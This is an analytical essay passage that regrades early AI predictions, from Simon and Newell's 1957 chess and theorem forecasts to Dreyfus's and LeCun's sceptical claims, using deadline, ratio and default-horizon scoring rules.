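Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote some of the first AI programs, including one that found proofs in logic. Simon presented their joint predictions on 14 November 1957, in a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh, and they published the text in early 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Within ten years, they said, a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would also "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Their fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

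Ten years from the speech is 14 November 1967. In University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science* (2013), the philosopher William Rapaport counts from publication and gives 1968. In a tribute reprinted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, the chess programmer Hans Berliner remembered the speech as being in 1956, which would move the deadline to 1966. These differences don't affect any of the verdicts.

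A few missing words can change how a prediction is graded. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech at length, but its copy of the psychology prediction stops after "qualitative statements". That version was already true in 1957, because most psychological theories were qualitative statements. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, gives the rest of the sentence, "about the characteristics of computer programs", which makes the prediction bold and false.

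Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser traces this prediction to 1960, though people usually date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book. The deadline is therefore 1980, although a generous grader could count the reprint as a renewed prediction and allow him until 1985.

Marvin Minsky's best-known prediction comes from his 1967 textbook on computation. He wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". *Marvin Minsky*, an entry on the prediction-tracking website AGIRecord, omits the first part, although it is easier to check than the second. The entry counts a generation as thirty years and sets the deadline at 1997.

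A more extreme prediction that people often attribute to Minsky shouldn't count. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Muehlhauser reports that Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and the article had other obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. With that range, the 1970 prediction would stay open until 2370. But the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing McCarthy's view dates from 1981, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was.

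In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He defined this as a machine that would easily outdo the cleverest person at every kind of mental work. The deadline for his prediction is therefore 31 December 2000, or a year earlier if the century is counted as in popular usage.

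Good's other guesses changed considerably over time. In 1959 he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which gives a range from about 1984 to 2004.

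In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing argued that thinking machines, if people could build them, would soon outstrip us. He said we should then expect them to take control "at some stage", but gave no date.

### The chess champion

IBM's Deep Blue completed its 3½–2½ win over Garry Kasparov on 11 May 1997, 39 years and 178 days after the speech. The ratio of actual to predicted time is 39.5 / 10, or just under 4. Allowing 30 per cent for lateness would have extended the deadline only to November 1970.

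Deep Blue beat Kasparov but won no title. Kasparov had broken with the international chess federation in 1993 and was the champion of a rival association. Crocker (1997), in a reply to Sullivan, also objected that IBM had tuned Deep Blue to Kasparov's style and that it would probably have lost to somebody who played very differently. A strict grader could therefore date the prediction's fulfillment to December 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion. That makes the wait 49 years and the ratio 4.9.

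An even more literal grader could say that the prediction has neither succeeded nor failed, because only people can enter the world championship and Simon and Newell made an exception in case the rules barred computers. But the rules weren't what held computers back in 1967, since the strongest programs of 1968 still played well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*. The exception was presumably meant to keep a refusal to let a computer compete from counting against them. On that reading, they get credit for a computer's win over the best human player, but the exception doesn't excuse the lack of such a win by 1967.

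### Which theorem?

Sullivan's best candidate for the theorem was the answer to the Robbins problem. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether a certain short list of axioms was enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. Software from Argonne National Laboratory proved in 1996 that it was. Sullivan pointed out that the program had proved the theorem but not discovered it, since people had worked on the question for sixty years.

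Simon and Newell themselves objected to weakening words like "discover". Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the mathematician Richard Bellman attacked them in 1958 for describing machines that "think", "learn" and "create" without explaining the terms. Simon and Newell answered that they meant by the words "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". If "discover" also has its human meaning, a program that settles somebody else's question has arguably done only half of what they predicted. But mathematicians usually credit a theorem to whoever proves it, so the Robbins proof is a defensible choice.

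An AI result from 2026 fits the wording better. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. Erdős had asked the question but expected the opposite answer, so the model discovered the answer as well as proving it. A grader who doubts that this theorem is important enough can wait six more months for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, so that proof has the same weakness as the Robbins proof.

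Sullivan also mentioned the four-colour theorem, which is that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Its 1976 proof needed both people and computers.

| Event | What the computer did | Wait since the speech | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, June 1976 | Checked the many cases to which people had reduced the problem | 18.6 years | 1.9 |
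| Robbins problem, October 1996 | Found the proof | 38.9 years | 3.9 |
| Unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | Found that the conjecture was false and proved it | 68.5 years | 6.9 |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Contributed to the proof | 69.0 years | 6.9 |

The prediction misses its deadline whichever event we choose, but the ratio can be below 2 or nearly 7. Counting the ten years from publication instead of the speech changes the ratio by less than 0.1. Anyone who quotes a ratio should therefore say which theorem it refers to.

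### Music and psychology

The music prediction was less bold than it sounds. In the same speech, Simon said that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that "a competent judge" had told him its music was aesthetically interesting. To fulfil the prediction, a computer had to write music that several critics approved of instead of one judge, and that had "considerable" aesthetic value instead of just being interesting.

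The prediction probably still failed, since no computer's music seems to have won critics' admiration by 1967. In the 1990s a program by the composer David Cope wrote pieces in the style of Bach that some listeners took for real Bach. If those pieces count, the ratio is between about 3 and 4. But fooling some listeners is different from winning critics' admiration, and critics disagreed about Cope's program.

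On the psychology prediction, Sullivan suggested in 1997 that computer models of thought had become influential, citing Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works* as an example. But the prediction was about most theories, and most psychologists still state theirs in ordinary prose, sometimes with equations. The prediction remains unfulfilled after 69 years, and the ratio is already above 6.9.

### The broader claims in late 2026

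The other predictions are about machines that match or surpass people in general. Machines are now much closer to this in mental work than in physical work. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models can complete about half of a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In physical work, even the robot that folded towels in an industrial laundry was slower than an ordinary worker.

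Simon's prediction that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" is therefore unfulfilled, 46 years after its first deadline. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, including handling rough, irregular surroundings and serving customers face to face.

The context shows that Simon did not expect mass unemployment by 1980, but it only slightly weakens the technical claim. A person can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine does better, as long as the machine's lead is larger in other jobs. Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do every job and that people would still do many of them.

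The economic forecast has proved much more accurate than the technical one. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, calls the essay "marvelous but somewhat neglected" and treats it as a vision of the late twentieth century's machine-aided economy. In 2026, robots still struggle most in untidy physical surroundings.

Minsky's prediction covers only the intellect and is arguably true now. Models write software, translate and settle old questions in mathematics, so it is hard to name many kinds of mental work that lie wholly outside the machine's realm. Whether anyone has "substantially solved" the problem of AI is more debatable, and AGIRecord's entry says that nobody has. If we accept 2026 as the year of fulfilment, the wait was 59 years, which gives a ratio of 2.0 for a thirty-year generation and 3.0 for a twenty-year one.

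Simon and Newell similarly claimed in 1957 that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. Muehlhauser takes "visible future" to mean within a few decades, which makes the prediction another failure. Conversable Economist judged in 2020 that we were still "a considerable distance" from such machines. We are much closer now, but a strict grader would still call the claim unfulfilled because it covers the whole range of problems.

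Good's ultraintelligent machine has to be far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, so one clear exception shows that it doesn't exist yet. Designing better machines is the activity Good cared about most. Epoch AI, a research group, tested this ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently devised. The better of two models that had not seen the human method achieved 15 per cent of that method's gain. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

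The missed deadline doesn't strictly refute Good, because an event can be more probable than not and still fail to happen. But his forecast was poor when scored as a probability, because any probability above 0.5 for an event that did not happen gives an absolute error above 0.5, which is worse than answering "fifty-fifty".

Turing set no date for his 1951 claim that machines would take control, which they have not done. A grader could borrow a deadline from his best-known dated prediction. In 1950, as Armstrong and Sotala summarise it, Turing estimated that machines would have a 30 per cent pass rate on his test by 2000. Applying the same fifty-year horizon would set the deadline at 2001 and make the claim a failure. That would be unfair, because passing a conversation test some of the time is far easier than taking control, and because Turing was describing what would follow if people built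 thinking machines, not forecasting when they would build them.

### The regrading table

| Claim | Shortest fair deadline | Longest fair deadline | Open until fulfilled | Ratio of actual to predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | November 1967: failed | End of 1968: failed | Fulfilled in 1997 | 3.9 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | November 1967: failed | End of 1968: failed | Fulfilled in 1996 or 2026 | 3.9 or 6.9 |
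| Simon and Newell, 1957: music that critics value | November 1967: probably failed | End of 1968: probably failed | Arguably fulfilled in the 1990s | About 3 to 4 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories | November 1967: failed | End of 1968: failed | Unresolved | Over 6.9 |
| Simon, 1960: any work a man can do | End of 1980: failed | End of 1985: failed | Unresolved | Over 3.3 |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | End of 1999: failed | End of 2000: failed | Unresolved | Over 1.7 |
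| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | End of 1987: failed | End of 1997: failed | Arguably fulfilled by 2026 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Turing, 1951: machines take control | None | None | Unresolved | None |

Every prediction in the table gets the same grade under its shortest and longest fair deadlines, because none of the predicted events happened between the two. Minsky's "generation" leaves a ten-year gap, from 1987 to 1997, but nobody could reasonably say that AI was substantially solved in that time. The chess prediction would have needed a deadline of forty years instead of ten to come true.

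Removing the deadline altogether makes a much bigger difference. The predictions about chess and the theorem change from failed to fulfilled, and those about music and AI being "substantially solved" arguably do too. The predictions about psychology, human work and the ultraintelligent machine change from failed to unresolved, and are not fulfilled under any of the four rules. Turing's claim stays unresolved because it never had a deadline.

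Good's minimum ratio of 1.7 looks better than the 3.9 for chess only because he gave himself 35 years, while Simon and Newell gave themselves ten. A computer has since beaten the chess champion, but nobody has built Good's machine. If nobody ever does, his ratio will not reach 3.9 until about 2102.

### Deleting the dates

None of the seven dated predictions succeeded by its deadline. Without the deadlines ("within ten years", "within a generation" and so on), at least two succeeded, none failed, and the rest are open or debatable.

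A grader who counts only closed claims would then give the pioneers 100 per cent. Counting open claims as failures would lower their score to 2 out of 7 (29 per cent), or 4 out of 7 (57 per cent) if both arguable cases count as correct.

The date of grading also matters more when the predictions have no deadlines. At the end of 1995, the undated list would have had no clear successes or failures to score. Eighteen months later, it would have had two clear successes and a perfect score on closed claims. With their deadlines, the same predictions had the same poor record in both years.

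### Simon's defence

Simon did not think the chess prediction had failed. In September 1998 Rapaport wrote to ask him where it had appeared in print. In his reply, which is in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon gave the reference and called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that in an equivalent position he would make them again for the same reasons, and added in brackets that some people never seem to learn.

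Simon admitted that the timing was off, by a factor of 4 according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. After his death, Astrobiology Magazine arranged some of his past statements as an imaginary interview, which Vox (2003) copied to a computer-chess forum. In the interview, Simon calls himself "a little too far-sighted with chess" and says that the machines of the time were too slow.

The arithmetic supports his point about speed. Each player typically has 30 or 40 possible moves, so one move by each side leads to about 1,000 positions. Two moves by each side lead to about a million positions, and three lead to about a billion. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, so it could examine a billion in five seconds, which was far beyond any computer of the 1950s.

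But if speed was what computers lacked, Simon's reasons for the prediction look weaker. The 1957 speech was about heuristic methods, which solve problems with rules of thumb, as people do, instead of searching every possibility. Berliner laughed when he read about the chess program behind the prediction, because he saw nothing in it that resembled master play. The program had never played a tournament game. Berliner later credited the success of computer chess to brute force.

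Simon disputed this account of Deep Blue. In Seirawan, Simon and Munakata's *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), he and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata argue that better chess knowledge explains most of its improvement since losing to Kasparov in 1996. Its speed had only doubled. After discarding poor options, Deep Blue considered four or five moves at each turn, so twice the speed let it look ahead by about

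ln 2 / ln 4.5 ≈ 0.46

of one player's turn. Yet grandmasters who watched the match saw a qualitative change in how it played. This is good evidence about the last year of improvement. It doesn't show that a program with the same knowledge could have beaten Kasparov at 1960s speeds, and Simon himself said that the early machines couldn't have done it.

Berliner recalled another defence that Simon gave in conversation: bold predictions galvanise a field towards important goals. Simon would mention Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight as an example. The prediction may have encouraged people to work on computer chess, but even if Simon meant it as a goal, motivating people doesn't make it accurate. He had also called it successful futurology.

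### Right but early?

Writers often judge the chess and theorem predictions to have been right but early. According to *ai a velka ocekavani 1* (2025), they came true, or approximately true, "within 40 years rather than 10". The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had expected Kasparov to win easily, but in the same 1997 article as Simon he concluded that a human defeat was inevitable, "whether the date was 1997 or 2007". AGIRecord is stricter and lists the chess prediction as incorrect.

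There is a good case for giving the pioneers some credit. Armstrong and Sotala define a prediction as something that constrains our expectations of the future. Even without its date, the chess prediction does this, because it rules out a future in which computers never get good enough at chess. *AI timeline predictions* notes that people in the early days of computing were very willing to call AI impossible, so the prediction was worth making.

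The argument for holding early forecasters to their dates is that other people needed dates to make plans. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" and asked whether he would live that long. "Eventually" is little help to someone deciding what to fund or study. Some people apparently did plan on fast progress. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

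Bad luck is a poor explanation for the missed dates. If Simon and Newell had given each of their four predictions an even chance, and the four were independent, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If they had been 80 per cent sure of each, it would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. The predictions were not really independent, because all four assumed that heuristic programming would advance quickly. It is therefore fairer to say that the two men made one large mistake about speed than four separate ones. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) found general overconfidence among experts in its case studies, which include the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field.

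"Right but early" would be more useful if the pioneers had been early by a consistent factor, because readers could then correct for it. Judging by chess, we would multiply every horizon by four. This also works for the theorem prediction if we accept the Robbins proof. It moves the date for machines that can do any human work to 2040, which may turn out to be about right. But it moves the transformation of psychology to 1997, and that still hasn't happened. If a generation is 25 years, it moves Minsky's prediction to 2067, four decades after it arguably came true.

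We can also tell only in hindsight that a prediction was "right but early". In 1968 a defender could have said this of all four of Simon and Newell's predictions. The chess and psychology predictions came from the same speech and had the same deadline, and nothing in their wording showed which would come true within forty years and which would still be open after 69. "Right but early" is a fair summary of the chess prediction, but as a defence of the pioneers' forecasting in general, it leaves out the predictions that have not come true.

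Other people at the time chose better dates. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications gave no timeline at all, and he suspects that sceptical researchers had less reason to write about the subject than optimists did. A 1972 survey covered a wider group of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of these, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent expected them to take more than 50. By 2022, the last group had turned out to be right. Many of them may have agreed with Simon and Minsky about what was possible, but they chose a better date, and a grader who ignores dates would give them no credit for it.

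## Claims that AI would never do something, or not for a long time

In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. If he had said that no computer would *ever* beat him, a grader would have had to leave the claim open in 1978 and mark it as a failure in 1989, when the program Deep Thought beat him. Levy would have got no credit, though he would have understood computer chess just as well. Graders treat other sceptics who set no deadline the same way, even if they were right for decades.

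### What Dreyfus wrote about chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is probably the best-known sceptic about computer chess, partly because people have attributed claims to him that he didn't make. *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) traced the stories about him to their sources. *Newsweek* reported in 1997 that Dreyfus had once said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. In 2017 the philosopher Daniel Dennett told the BBC that Dreyfus had said computers would never play good chess.

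Dreyfus (1965) reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that a ten-year-old novice had already beaten a chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw in October 1960. He also wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 he lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and a newsletter printed the game with his words as the only comment.

Dreyfus protested that his sentence stated a fact about 1965 and was not a prediction. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, asked whether Dreyfus would have written it if he had known that a strong program was about to appear. He probably wouldn't have, but a grader still shouldn't score the sentence, because it makes no claim about any later year.

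Other passages in the 1965 paper do make claims about the future. Dreyfus accepted that a computer could in principle calculate chess completely, since the rules are explicit and the game is finite. He denied that this was possible in practice, and listed chess and Go as "uncomputable games". If he meant that no computer could work through every possible game, he is still right. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that this would take a computer about 10<sup>90</sup> years, so a computer a trillion times as fast would still need about 10<sup>78</sup> years.

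Dreyfus was wrong about the alternative, which was to use heuristics to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate positions. He argued that a definition of "danger", for instance, would depend on other judgements that themselves depended on danger. Unless the programmer cut this circle short, in which case "the machine's play will be crude", the program would get stuck in a loop and couldn't play. But by 1989 chess programs had beaten grandmasters.

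On The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, the day after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, Dreyfus said he had accepted from the beginning that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. That is accurate, but it leaves out his prediction about crude play. He also said everybody had known computers would eventually win, but according to the Computer History Museum, a panel of experts at a 1984 conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the top human player.

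In June 1966, *The New Yorker* quoted Simon's prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, then reported that according to Dreyfus "computers can't, and won't". Martin and Williams point out that this could mean "ever", which turned out to be false, or "within the ten years", which turned out to be true.

### Poetry, Go and a pushed table

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program devoted only to chess would beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game by saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." The speculation has no date, but it implies that general intelligence would arrive no later than unbeatable chess. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved him wrong 18 years later.

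Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, called the speculation "thoroughly disproved" even before that, when Deep Blue could beat "almost anyone" but had lost its first match to Kasparov. Davis also thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. He expected this point to hold even after a program beat the human champion, so it isn't really a prediction about chess.

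Hofstadter soon gave up the link between chess and general intelligence. In 1996 The Spokesman-Review quoted him calling Deep Blue's first win against Kasparov "a watershed event" that had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. But in a 2023 interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed Deep Blue and the later Go programs among the systems that had shaken his views. He recalled thinking that anything like a human mind was possible in principle but "hundreds of years" away. Graders should be careful with that figure because he was recalling an opinion from decades earlier.

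In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go — maybe even longer". Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 18.6 years later, in March 2016. Hut's estimate was more than five times too long, while Simon and Newell's estimate of ten years for chess was about four times too short. Because Hut said only that it "may" take a century, a strict grader might not score his remark.

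A prediction that AI will not do something for a long time can also fail quickly. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalled telling his students, after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, that it would be "many years" before computers could challenge the best humans. Deep Blue won the rematch about fifteen months after the first match, and McDermott admitted that he had been wrong.

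Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, made a bolder claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, he said, the object moves with it, but no text in the world explains this. He concluded that a machine trained only on text would never learn it, even if it was as powerful as a "GPT-5000". The newest model in the series was then GPT-3. By 2023, text-trained chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. They could also handle variations on his example, which suggests they were not just repeating his own explanation from the podcast. The claim could still be defended by saying that answering correctly is not the same as understanding tables, but that changes it from a claim about what a machine can learn to say into one about what goes on inside the machine.

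### The verdicts after 10, 25 and 50 years

The table shows whether six claims held at three ages. "Held" means nothing had refuted the claim by then. A refutation is permanent, so we can already mark refuted claims as failed for future dates.

| Claim | What happened | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965: heuristic chess programs will play crudely or not at all | Programs had beaten grandmasters by 1989 | Arguable | Failed | Failed |
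| *The New Yorker* on Dreyfus, 1966: no computer will ever be chess champion | Deep Blue won in 1997 | Held | Held | Failed |
| Hofstadter, 1979: no pure chess program will beat everyone | Deep Blue won in 1997 | Held | Failed | Failed |
| Dreyfus, 1997: a robot that works by symbolic rules won't understand natural language | No such robot by late 2026 | Held | Held | Open until 2047 |
| Hut, 1997: perhaps a hundred years until a computer beats people at Go | AlphaGo won in 2016 | Held | Failed | Failed |
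| LeCun, 2022: a text-trained model will never learn that an object moves with its table | Chatbots gave the right answer by 2023 | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Four of the six claims held for ten years, and two held for twenty-five. By 2026, five had closed, all as failures, so a grader who counts only closed claims would give the sceptics 0 per cent and no credit for the years their claims held.

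The misreported version of Dreyfus's view does better at 25 years than what he actually wrote. It sounds bolder, but it took longer to prove false because becoming champion is much harder than playing chess that isn't crude. The first row is "arguable" at ten years because Dreyfus never said how well a program had to play for its chess not to be crude.

People remember the claims in the table because something dramatic refuted them, so the table doesn't show that sceptics are usually wrong by year 50. If a researcher had written in 1960 that no machine would ever do every human job, the claim would still be unrefuted after 66 years, but hardly anybody would quote it.

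### "Never" and "not with these methods"

In 1997, on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, Dennett challenged Dreyfus to name some tasks that Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, would never be able to do, and to promise not to change the criteria later. Dreyfus answered that Cog would not understand natural language if its programmers had it manipulate symbols by rules. But he saw no reason why a computer that imitated the brain's neurons could not be intelligent.

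Dreyfus's claim is about the limits of symbolic rules, not of machines in general. It doesn't need a date if we read it as a claim about order, that no machine will understand language until engineers try something other than symbolic rules. The claim is false if a rule-based program understands language first and true if another kind of program does. Today's language models are neural networks, so Dreyfus was right if what they do counts as understanding.

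Dreyfus had argued differently in 1965, writing that significant progress in areas such as translating natural language would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain. That progress has since come from neural networks running on digital computers, the kind he had ruled out. Taken literally, the 1965 claim failed, while the 1997 one has held.

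A sympathetic grader could point out that Dreyfus also quoted Shannon's hope for a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is a fair description of a neural network. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, revisits the four areas in which Dreyfus saw stagnation and judges that neural networks outperform people in three of them: game playing, language translation and pattern recognition. The exception was problem solving, but that exception looks less secure since a model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 2026. These successes support Dreyfus if a neural network counts as a new sort of computer, but refute him if it is just another program on a digital computer.

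Go raises the same difficulty. Suppose Hut had said that no computer would beat the best players with the methods of 1997. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search that tried promising lines of play. Neural networks were decades old in 1997, but nobody could train ones as large as AlphaGo's, and the kind of search it used dates from 2006. I would count AlphaGo as a new method, but somebody who classed it as "neural networks plus search" would not.

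Martin and Williams make a similar case about Deep Blue. Dreyfus had considered exhaustive search, mathematical shortcuts and heuristics, but not a machine that drew on 700,000 stored grandmaster games. When a position had come up before, Deep Blue could give extra weight to moves that had worked, and sometimes play one without searching. Martin and Williams think Dreyfus's argument does not cover this method. Their account fits the opening, but games eventually reach positions that nobody has recorded. Deep Blue then had to rely on the search and heuristics that Dreyfus expected to produce crude play.

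Papert found a related problem in Dreyfus's statement that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near". If Greenblatt's chess program counted as a significant development, it had already crossed the boundary. If it didn't, the boundary might lie beyond what most people can do. A claim that a boundary is "near" is as hard to grade as a claim that something will happen "soon", and when the claim is about methods, the grader may have to decide where the boundary is.

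### Is an impossibility argument a forecast?

A philosopher could object to assigning deadlines to claims that machines cannot think, because an argument does not become sounder by lasting 25 years. Some arguments also involve no prediction about what machines will do. In his Chinese Room argument, the philosopher John Searle claimed that running a program is not enough for understanding, so even a machine that behaved exactly like a person would not refute his argument.

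Armstrong and Sotala define predictions broadly enough to include claims that something is impossible, because someone who learns that perpetual-motion machines are impossible stops expecting a future that contains them. Armstrong and Sotala suggest grading the testable part of an argument. For example, if one team builds an AI from advanced algorithms and another builds one from modified human brains, a reader convinced by Searle should expect the second team to be more likely to produce something that *seems* conscious, which we could check.

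They also apply this method to the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, which amounts to "nobody can prove this statement within the system". They suggest testing instead whether self-reference will cause problems that programmers of advanced AI have to deal with. The risk in the method is that the new claim is much easier to satisfy than the original, and Lucas should not get credit for it as if he had written it. Armstrong and Sotala warn against weakening or strengthening an argument to suit one side.

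The objection works for Searle, who should not be graded on when chatbots became fluent. It doesn't work for Dreyfus, because he used the slow progress of the early 1960s as evidence and urged researchers to take stock before they invested "more time and money". In giving that advice, he was forecasting what further investment would achieve.

### The sceptics missing from the graph

Leaving out never-claims also distorts the history of opinion. *AI timeline predictions* plots the predicted wait for AI against the year each prediction was made. No dated prediction in the collection from before the 1990s put AI more than fifty years away, but later ones often did, which makes it look as though people had become more cautious.

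Armstrong calls this "something of an artefact". In the early days of computing, many people said that AI was impossible, but they do not appear on the graph because they gave no date. More recent sceptics seem more likely to give one, such as "in a century or two", and so to appear.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose we ask ten people in 1960 and another ten in 2010.

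| | 1960 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| "In 20 years" | 4 people | 4 people |
| "Never" | 6 people | None |
| "In 150 years" | None | 6 people |
| Median wait among dated answers | 20 years | 150 years |
| Mean wait among dated answers | 20 years | 98 years |
| Share expecting AI within 50 years | 40% | 40% |

The median rises by 130 years even though the share of people who expect AI within fifty years stays the same. Some opinions changed, since anyone who answers "in 150 years" accepts that AI is possible, but nobody became more doubtful about the near future.

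Leaving out the sceptics also makes the people of 1960 look worse than they were. Only the four optimists are on the graph, and by 2010 all four have been wrong for thirty years. A reader would conclude that everybody in 1960 was too optimistic, though most had made no such prediction. The same problem affects Armstrong's finding that recent predictions resemble the ones that have already failed, because that comparison also omits the early sceptics.

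We can't tell how strong the effect is in the real data. Of the 257 statements in the collection, 162 have no usable date. Some of these are claims of impossibility, such as the argument that computers can't think because they don't have bodies, but others are plans or conditional scenarios. Comparing the share of people who expect AI within a fixed time, as in the last row of the table, avoids the problem if "never" is counted as a "no". This is easy in surveys that offer an open-ended last answer, like the "more than 50 years" that 42 per cent of computer scientists chose in 1972.

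### One horizon for "will" and "will not"

Brooks set a deadline for his sceptical claims by defining "not in my lifetime" as not before 2050. When a sceptic gave no date, a grader can apply the same default horizon *h* to "will not" as to "will". If two people make opposite claims in year *t*, the one who said "will" is right if the event happens by *t* + *h*, and otherwise the other is right. If the grader uses a range of deadlines instead of one, the two grades add up to 1, as they did for Kurzweil and Kapor.

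We can test the rule on two predictions about the chess championship. In November 1957, Simon and Newell claimed that a computer would be champion within ten years, but we ignore the time limit here. In June 1966, *The New Yorker* said "can't, and won't", which we take to mean that it would never happen.

| Default horizon | "Will", from November 1957 | "Won't", from June 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Failed in 1967 | Held until 1976 |
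| 25 years | Failed in 1982 | Held until 1991 |
| 35 years | Failed in 1992 | Failed in 1997 |
| 50 years | Fulfilled in 1997 | Failed in 1997 |

With a horizon of 35 years, both the optimists and the sceptic were wrong. Deep Blue won 39.5 years after the optimists' claim and 30.9 years after the sceptic's, so any horizon between those figures gives the same result. Arb's default of 37 years for Clarke would be one example. If the sceptic had spoken first, some horizons would make both sides right.

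To decide who won an argument, a grader should use one deadline for both sides. The sceptic wins if the deadline is the end of 1990, and Simon and Newell win if it is the end of 2000. Equal horizons, which give each claim the same number of years to succeed or fail, are better for comparing people's records.

Shorter horizons favor "never" over "eventually", even when both predictions are judged at the same horizon. In the earlier example of a hundred inventions, 8 appeared within five years, 48 within forty and 60 within eighty. Someone who said "never" to all of them would be right about 92 at five years, 52 at forty and 40 at eighty, and someone who said "eventually" would be right about the rest. Being right about "never" for five years is therefore weak evidence of skill.

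The grader should also avoid calling a claim that something will never happen "correct" just because it held until the default horizon. Someone who said in 1966 that no computer would ever be chess champion was making a claim about more than the next 25 years. The grader could accurately record that claim as "held for 25 years, refuted in 1997", and the undated version of Simon and Newell's claim as "unfulfilled after 25 years, fulfilled in 1997".
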